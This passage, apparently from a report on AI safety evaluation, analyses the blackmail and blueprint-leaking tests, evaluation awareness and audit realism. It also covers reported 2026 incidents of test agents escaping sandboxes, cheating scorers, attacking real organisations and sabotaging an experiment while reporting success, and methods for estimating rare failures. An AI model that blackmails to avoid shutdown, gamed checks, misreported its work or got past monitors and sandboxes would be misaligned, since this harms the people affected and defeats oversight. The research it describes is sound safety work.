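Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published later in 2025, extended the test to 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI system that monitored a fictional company's emails and could send messages without human approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon. In another scenario, a competitor asked Alex for confidential defence blueprints.

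The researchers varied two kinds of pressure. In a goal conflict, the system prompt gave the model a goal, usually to serve American interests, while the company was moving in a different direction. In a replacement threat, the model learned that a new system would take over later that day. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which some of the models misbehaved:

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, replacement threat only | Leaked blueprints, goal conflict only |
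|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When neither pressure was present, no model blackmailed anyone, so access to a secret was not enough to cause blackmail. The only leak was in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. But the rates depended so heavily on the details that no single number describes a model's tendency to blackmail people. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed the goal conflict, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from zero to 12% after a small addition to the prompt.

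The high blackmail rates for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 partly reflect the researchers' effort, because they had repeatedly adjusted their prompts to make those two models more likely to misbehave. The high rates for other developers' models are more surprising, because nobody had adjusted the prompts for them. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a different version of the scenario might have led that model to blackmail, and Anthropic did not look for one.

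The researchers tried telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, but this helped only partly. Its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking blueprints from 96% to 75%.

Anthropic also built a version that it called "extremely contrived", to test whether there were acts that models would never commit, whatever the pressure. The executive was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. The researchers excluded models that seemed to misunderstand the scenario and reported results for ten. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert, while DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs.

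### The criticism that the tests were contrived

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers at the time reported impressive feats of signing until the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that people who design AI tests may likewise prompt the behaviour they report.

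They distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). In their view, the blackmail study shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but provides relatively little evidence of their propensity to do so or of how common it would be in the real world. The scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure, and nobody knows whether it would have acted the same way in a less contrived one.

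Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that menacing stories make some results look worse than they are. If a prompt contains an instruction to recommend one dessert and a remark that another is better, nobody will be alarmed when the model sometimes recommends the other. They argue that in many reports of models resisting shutdown, the model likewise receives two conflicting instructions and sometimes follows one and sometimes the other.

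This criticism fits some studies better than the blackmail study. In the version with only a replacement threat, the prompt gave the model no goal to pursue, and the emails said its replacement had the same priorities, so the model was not choosing between two instructions. *Agentic Misalignment* also had control conditions, which Summerfield and colleagues found missing or inadequate in much of the field.

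Anthropic acknowledged in the main text that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, that it expected such scenarios to be uncommon for current models, and that it knew of no real case. It also mentioned a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect. The prompt contained so few irrelevant details that a model might have used the affair simply because it was there, as a reader expects a gun in the first act of a play to go off later.

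But removing the goal did not make the prompt neutral. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes an instruction from the blackmail scenario to analyse the situation and what it implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. This wording invites a model to think about its own survival, and the rates in the table cannot show how much of the blackmail depended on it.

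Blackmail was the model's only way to avoid replacement, but in every run it could have let itself be replaced, which was an acceptable response and required no skill or speed. By contrast, in some of the simulated encounters with ACAS X, a pilot swerved so late that no advice could have prevented a near collision. The narrow choice of actions does not excuse the blackmail, though it does make the blackmail rate a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

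How much it matters that the scenarios are contrived depends on what the test is meant to show. Anthropic used its results to argue that current safety training does not reliably prevent this behaviour. A few clear counterexamples, even very odd ones, are enough to support that claim, but they do not show that companies run a serious risk of blackmail when they give a model access to their email.

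### Rare situations and unconvincing ones

People who call a scenario contrived may mean that it would hardly ever occur or that the model did not treat it as real. In a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate questions. They ask whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model behaves in the test as it would outside one. The rate of harm in use depends on both answers:

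P(blackmail) = P(situation) × P(blackmail | situation).

The rarity of a situation lowers the expected rate of harm, but the rate isn't always negligible. Suppose companies run a million email agents every day, and once in every 100 million agent-days, an agent is about to be shut down, holds damaging information about the person responsible, and has no one else to appeal to. That would happen between three and four times a year. At the 84% rate from the system card, it would lead to about three blackmail attempts a year.

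The first factor also depends on how broadly one describes the situation, as it did with the Cruise robotaxi. An email agent is very unlikely to face an executive who is having a secret affair and shuts it down at 5 p.m., but an agent is much more likely to be in a position to harm someone who is blocking its task. Lynch and colleagues mention a real case in which an autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. This case fits the broader description, though it involved no affair or shutdown, and one event is weak evidence of how often this happens. In 2026, agents under test also took unauthorised actions on real systems.

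Outsiders may also be able to create the situation. Anthropic points out that the models leaked blueprints even though they had no specific evidence that the request came from a genuine company. Anyone who can email a company's agent can supply at least part of such a scenario, and whether the failure occurs then depends on what an adversary does.

Real use may also be stranger than critics of these tests assume. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* argues that common prompting techniques, bugs, and design choices in the software that connects models to their tools lead to many bizarre setups in actual deployments. This is plausible, but a count of how often such setups occur would make the argument more useful.

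If a model does not treat the scenario as real, the problem lies in the second factor. Good and bad behaviour are then both weak evidence, as with Hilton's crudely redated newspaper articles. In the blackmail scenarios, a model may behave badly because the situation reads like a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but blackmails someone in 5% of the runs it treats as real. Its overall blackmail rate in testing is then 0.5%, and there is a 61% chance that 100 runs will contain no blackmail. The developer could then honestly report a rate of zero, even though the model would blackmail someone in one out of 20 real situations.

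A developer who dismisses bad behaviour in a test because the scenario was unconvincing must therefore also dismiss good behaviour in equally unconvincing scenarios. The same is not true of the objection that a situation is rare, because a model that behaves well in a convincing but very rare situation has passed a real test, although not a very important one.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. In one experiment, Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail scenario saying that the model was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and told it to consider which before acting. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 gave these answers:

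| Claude Opus 4's conclusion | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

Anthropic infers that its tests may underestimate how often models would misbehave in more realistic situations. Because blackmail was common without the notice, Anthropic also suggests that models may assume a scenario is real unless something prompts them to consider whether it is.

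The notice itself, by raising the possibility of a test, seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. The runs in which the model reached a conclusion account for 16 percentage points of the overall blackmail rate. Even if the model had blackmailed in all the remaining runs, the total would have been only 30%, compared with 86% or 96% in the versions without the notice.

The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% does not show that treating the scenario as real caused the blackmail, because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached. In some runs, the model may have played the role of Alex more fully, and then called the situation real and blackmailed Kyle because Alex would do both. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions.

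Researchers can also count how often a model says unprompted that it may be in a test. Lynch and colleagues did this for a scenario in which a coding agent at an AI company objected to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it replaced the training run's data with zeros and reported that the training run had succeeded. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini said that the scenario might be an evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

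These numbers are too small to show an effect, but they do not fit the pattern from the blackmail test, in which the model behaved much better when it called the scenario a test. So a developer who learns that a model suspected a test can't assume that it would behave worse in real use. Counting statements that a scenario is a test also misses any suspicion the model does not express. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test, and say that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

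Another method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. *Language models often know when they are being evaluated* used this method and found that models answered correctly more often than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object to the paper's title because an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but this does not mean that it knows whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, a model that can use clues in a transcript to classify it when asked may not use such clues, or consider the question at all, while it is working on a task.

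Developers can also test the effect of evaluation awareness by intervening inside the model. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. This is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing a model's statements, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. The 0% rate evidently depended in part on the model recognising the test.

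Even so, Sonnet 4.5 did not resort to blackmail in about 93% of the altered runs, so it seems to have improved on Opus 4. Its blackmail rate in a real situation could differ from 7%, because the suppression may have been incomplete or may have disturbed other processes in the model. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack.

A famous test is especially easy to recognise. According to the Opus 4 system card, an early version of that model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's earlier studies, probably because its training data included published transcripts of that study. Later models may likewise have been trained on descriptions of the blackmail scenario. A low blackmail rate in the original scenario is therefore weaker evidence about a new model than it was about Opus 4.

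### Rating how realistic a test looks

Many developers and researchers now use AI models to write and run such tests. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the users and the environment, and another, the target, responds. The first study with it tested 14 models using 111 starting instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic.

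One such measure is a filter that scores how realistic the auditor's messages are. The filter is off by default and requires a score of at least 0.6 when turned on, according to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for a version of the tool. A score of 0.6 does not mean that the target has a 60% chance of treating the message as real, and the target may notice clues that the filter misses. Groups that run the same scenario with different settings may also get results that are hard to compare.

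Researchers can also rate whole transcripts for realism. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses the realism win rate, which is how often a judge model picks a test transcript as more realistic than one from real use. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the test transcript about half the time.

Kissane and colleagues applied the measure to tests for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Ordinary Petri tests won 4.6% of comparisons on average. When the researchers gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments, the figure rose to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the less realistic tests were not badly misleading about reward hacking, although a judge could still usually recognise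 the improved tests. The result may not carry over to blackmail, because ordinary coding work gives models more opportunities to cheat than to blackmail.

The win rate also depends on how researchers measure it. *Measuring eval awareness*, a project by Achu Menon with Santiago Aranguri as mentor, found that judges rated a transcript as more realistic when it came second in the pair. Tests also looked more realistic in these comparisons than when the same judges scored transcripts separately, by 4 to 7 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and by 28 to 45 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain Kissane and colleagues reported was 28 points. A comparison between two versions of a test may still be sound if researchers use the same judge and balance the order of the transcripts, but the win rate itself is hard to interpret.

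Model judges can have other biases. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when the prompt said that a truthful label would help to train such refusals away, compared with 16.7% when it said that a false label would do so. The researchers had selected transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and models from other developers made far fewer such errors. The result is a reason to check a model's ratings against human ones, although these judges were not rating realism.

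There may be a limit to how realistic such a test can look. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that making the auditor's prompts harder to distinguish from real users' prompts did not make whole transcripts look more realistic. The paper found evidence that the main obstacles were the harmful nature of the scenarios and the unnatural structure of the conversations.

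A blackmail test has to contain an opportunity for blackmail, and very few real conversations do. A judge that has seen many real conversations will treat that opportunity as a sign of a test, however well the emails are written. It can therefore give a low realism score to a situation that is convincing but rare, confusing the two meanings of "contrived". Human raters may do the same, and they may also miss clues that a model could use to recognize a test, such as a resemblance to a published scenario.

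### Tests built from real use

Another approach is to start with a real deployment and change as little as possible. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes a way to run tests inside the software of an actual coding agent, so that the target receives a real system prompt and real tools. The researchers combined this with a process that repeatedly criticises and revises the auditor's messages. Together, these methods tripled the realism win rate and substantially reduced how often models said, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Models may say this less often because they are less suspicious or because they voice their suspicions less, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

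A developer that keeps records of real conversations could cut one off partway and have a new model write the next reply. The model's entire input would then come from real use. If the developer picked conversations at random, the results would also reflect how often each situation occurs.

But the records include only situations that have already occurred, and few or none may resemble the blackmail scenario. If one conversation in 100 million involves an agent with damaging information about the person who is about to shut it down, a random sample of a million will almost certainly contain no such conversation. The method also works best for a single reply. If the new model sends an email that the old one did not, the records contain no response to it, so someone has to invent one, and the test becomes partly staged again. Real records are therefore useful for finding common failures, but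 testing for rare ones still requires staged scenarios, which leaves doubt about whether the model treats the situation as real.

### How the claim had changed by 2026

In 2025, Anthropic said that Opus 4's extreme actions did not seem to reflect a tendency "present in ordinary contexts". The 2026 follow-up, which has two co-authors at Anthropic, is more cautious about what such tests can show. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic's later models do much better in the original blackmail tests, but also describe several new failures. They say these are not real-world incidents but call them "early warning signs".

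For most of the new failures, they report how often each occurred in 20 runs per model, but they warn readers not to rank models by these rates because they too had adjusted the scenarios to particular models. Twenty runs are also too few to establish that a failure is rare. With the type of confidence interval that Lynch and colleagues use, zero failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

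One of the new scenarios is much harder to dismiss as contrived. The founder of a failed startup asks an agent to help him close the company and notify its investors. The company's files record a $35,000 payment to the founder's personal account, and he asks the agent to remove the entry. Nobody threatens to shut the agent down, and it can refuse. In all 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 created or altered records in ways that could hide evidence against the founder. Grok 4.3 did so in 19 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

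Some dishonest founders will have an AI agent on their laptop, so it would be difficult for a developer to argue that nobody will ever make such a request. The developer could still argue that the models failed to recognise the fraud, or that they realised they were being tested.

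## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents under test

In the blackmail tests, the companies and their emails were fictional, so a model that misbehaved harmed nobody. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had attacked real organisations while being tested for hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published assessments of some of the models involved, so their expectations can be compared with what happened.

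### The incidents

The largest attack began in an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. According to OpenAI, agents in the test reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, played a smaller part.

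METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

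OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 was involved in one of the other two, and an internal research model in the other. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

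AISI had deliberately given its agents live internet access. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### What the testers had expected

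OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. It reports that in coding tests GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain low". In June, METR (2026) noted that the incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had therefore seen and disclosed this kind of behaviour before the break-in. The break-in does not show that "low" was wrong, because the word described coding work, not hacking tests.

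Many of OpenAI's observations came from "deployment simulation", in which the new model continues real conversations, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. For ChatGPT, for example, the method predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 conversation turns would break the harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method against real use of GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. That is good evidence about ordinary chats, but a sample of ChatGPT conversations is unlikely to include hundreds of agents sharing ways to cheat.

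The system card also reported that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Days later, a GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production system by reproducing a technique that another agent had already worked out. The system card's claim may well have been true of one agent working alone, but it was a poor guide to what an agent could do with help from hundreds of others.

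No public assessment seems to exist for the research model that did most of the damage. Developers usually publish system cards when they release a model, and OpenAI never intended to release this one.

In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that it appeared to be aware they were transgressive. The attacks fit that description but were worse than Anthropic had expected. Anthropic says that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The system card's claim about frequency can't be checked, because "sometimes" could mean almost any rate.

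There is no match or mismatch to report for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 or Anthropic's research model. Anthropic says its system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but its examples concern two other models.

AISI had judged the risk of giving agents open internet access acceptable for earlier, less capable models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The extent and severity of the behaviour surprised AISI. Simon Willison (2026), a software writer, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had combined internet access with disabled safety filters, though he wrote this after the event.

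### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had apparently believed the prompt and mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. If so, the failure could happen only in a misconfigured test, and fixing the configuration would prevent it.

Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, but the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It says it should not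 have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

The new explanation describes a much broader failure mode, because a model that explains away inconvenient evidence could do so in tasks that involve neither hacking nor a faulty test. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to engage in it.

### Warnings that came from the tests themselves

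OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" that involved "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that led them astray. None of the three was rare in this test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

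The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. An impossible task gave an agent a reason to persist and to look for help, and the message board then spread the problem to other agents, so the failure did not require three independent coincidences.

There had also been earlier warnings:

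- On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through an internal server. By 26 May others had succeeded, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this at around that time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

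Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Anthropic also had unnoticed evidence in its files. The earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July dated from April, but Anthropic noticed none of them until it searched for them. Its first search missed the January incident. Anthropic normally runs these tests before a release, so the Mythos 5 transcript may already have existed when the company wrote that model's system card.

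This affects d, the chance that a search detects plausible failures when they exist, because a test has to produce the failure and then somebody has to recognise it. If the tests produce a failure 90% of the time but reviewers notice only one in ten, d is 0.09, and a report that nothing serious turned up is almost no evidence of safety. With hundreds of thousands of long transcripts to review, recognising a failure may be harder than producing it.

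### Ten runs out of 122

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 8% thus depends partly on how many runs AISI gave each model. If Mythos 5 had done all 122 runs and taken unsanctioned actions as often as it did in its own, about 26 runs would have contained them. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used.

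The figure is even less informative about ordinary use. AISI told the agents to solve a hacking challenge, disabled the developers' filters, and did not tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Almost none of these conditions are present when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet. The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, but AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

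Rates for ordinary work are hard to compare with this one because they often use a different unit. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even a rate of 0.01% per completion can affect a noticeable share of long tasks. If each task consisted of 500 completions, and each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of such an action, about 5% of tasks would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, since a model that does this once in a task may well do it again.

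### Tests as part of exposure

Finding a failure only in artificial tests is reassuring if the tests stay artificial, but in these incidents they did not. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them, a mistake left Anthropic's tests open, and AISI had chosen not to close its own. The tasks were contrived but the targets were real, so the system could do harm in each run, and each run should be counted in the exposure along with ordinary use.

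*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an earlier example. In a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was working. The model escaped and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. The title of one section of the card refers to such behavior as "rare, highly-capable reckless actions."

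Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about 1 in 23,500. The company does so many runs that even this low rate led to intrusions at three organisations. The rate was low because few runs created the opportunity, not because the models usually declined it. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If one run in 10,000 offered such an opportunity, 141,006 runs would lead to about 11 harmful ones at the 80% rate and four at the 30% rate. These simulations may not predict real behaviour well, since the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

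Test runs can also be riskier than ordinary ones. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the level in the test setup. One run without them would then carry at least as much of this risk as 100 runs of the same task with them. Testers also run new models before anyone knows what those models can do.

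### Missing safeguards and later changes

All three organisations point out that the conditions were unusual and that the safeguards on released products were missing. OpenAI says that its production filters would have flagged the hacking tasks as unsafe. Anthropic estimates that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But a monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Extra safeguards add less protection when they fail for the same reason as the model.

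Anthropic still considers the behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other case as serious. This is useful evidence that such intrusions were rare across its own research work. But the scan looked first for signs of internet access, so it could not measure how often models reason in the same biased way without it. The scan also did not sample customer use.

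OpenAI shut down the research model, withdrew ExploitGym and restricted outside connections from its research systems. It has expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also plans to assess models that it uses only internally.

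AISI now requires testers to justify internet access. It is also introducing live monitoring, as well as checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has set security requirements for outside partners and added a test in which the task is both misconfigured and without a permitted solution. It had never tried that combination, and thinks other gaps probably remain. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently.

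## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

A developer can try to estimate the failure probability, which is the total probability of all failures, instead of judging failures one at a time and calling each one rare. Plain testing can do this for common failures, but very rare ones require more trials than most developers can run, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer trials.

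### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this equals 5%, then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. A million clean trials put the upper limit at 3 in a million, and a system with that rate would fail about 300 times in 100 million uses.

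The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the clean record can't show this. To reduce the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million clean trials, three times the number of uses.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that thinks one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car was worth deploying, and 300 million for 95% confidence.

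They found the same problem in simulation, where trials are much easier to run. One agent had to keep a humanoid body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls, and even with 300,000 episodes the chance would have been about 7%. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 had still not failed at the end, so the results could not be used to rank those 36.

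### Learning from weaker versions

A program that could predict where the agent would fail could direct the tests towards dangerous situations. But it would have to learn from examples of failure, and a good agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used examples from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They trained a neural network to predict whether the agent would fail from the starting conditions, such as the shape of a race track or the humanoid's initial pose.

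To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one that the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the number of episodes this took for the median of five agents. It also gives the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence:

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
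|---|---|---|
| Driving: finding one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: finding one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: estimating the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimating the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided testing makes failures look far more common than they are. To correct for this, the researchers used importance sampling, which means testing dangerous cases more often than they arise and giving each one less weight. If p(x) is the probability of a starting condition x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the tests, a failure that starts from x counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure.

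Suppose that one start in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the agent fails in a tenth of the dangerous starts and in no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so 1,000 random tests would almost certainly find no failures. If half of the 1,000 tests use dangerous starts, the agent will fail about 50 times. Dangerous starts are 5,000 times as common in these tests as in normal use, so each failure is counted as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the 50 failures add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 tests gives the correct rate, 1 in 100,000.

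The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the failures of the finished agent. If the finished agent has a failure mode that the weaker versions lacked, the network may rate the relevant starts as safe, and the tests will rarely include them. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but almost every individual estimate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues knew that this had not happened in their tests because they had measured the true rates with up to 20 million random episodes, a check that a developer who needs the method cannot make.

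This assumption is less safe for failures that require competence. If a language model is too weak to break into a server, it provides no examples of break-ins for predicting what a stronger model will do. Old failures can also mislead because an agent may stop failing in those cases but still fail in new ones. Uesato and colleagues also tested agents by rerunning them from the starting conditions where they had failed during training, a simple method that often worked well. One humanoid agent passed all of these tests but could still fall, much as KataGo learned to resist the attacks used in its training but not new ones.

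### How long it takes to find a failure

Ziegler and colleagues measured how long people need to find a failure, which is easier to obtain than a failure rate. Their system continued stories one sentence at a time, and a classifier rejected any sentence it flagged as introducing an injury. Contractors wrote examples of injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to its training data.

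The contractors had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. With it, they needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. By this measure, the training roughly doubled the classifier's resistance to attack.

It had made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. A random test set contained 2,447 sentences with injuries, and the classifiers from each stage of training missed two or three of them. An earlier version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues estimates that the filtered system let through 3.0 injuries per 100,000 sentences with the original classifier and 2.2 with the final one. The 95% intervals run from zero to 7.0 and from zero to 5.6, so the difference could easily be chance. At either rate, 100 million sentences would contain more than 2,000 injuries.

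Search time and failure rate can diverge because how easily people think of a failure may not match how often it occurs in use. The contractors could write any coherent sentence, including many that the story generator would almost never produce. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 weaknesses, and contractors can easily guess 900 of them, but nearly all failures in real stories come from the other 100. Fixing those 900 would make the contractors' search much longer but barely change the failure rate.

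Search time also depends on who is searching and what tools they use, so a developer's report that experts took a week to find a failure reflects the experts and their tools as well as the system. People took about one and a half times as long to fool the same classifier without the tool as with it. In an informal trial with a single contractor, the tool had seemed to make a tenfold difference.

The researchers later came to think that their first announcement had been too positive. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would slow those attacks without making the classifier much safer against anything else. In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said that other kinds of attack would probably still work.

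### Forecasting from the worst queries

Language models give testers extra information because their output is partly random. A model may refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply the thousandth time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. An ordinary test that tries two queries once each may record a refusal for both, even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

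Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse. They give a query with elicitation probability p the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

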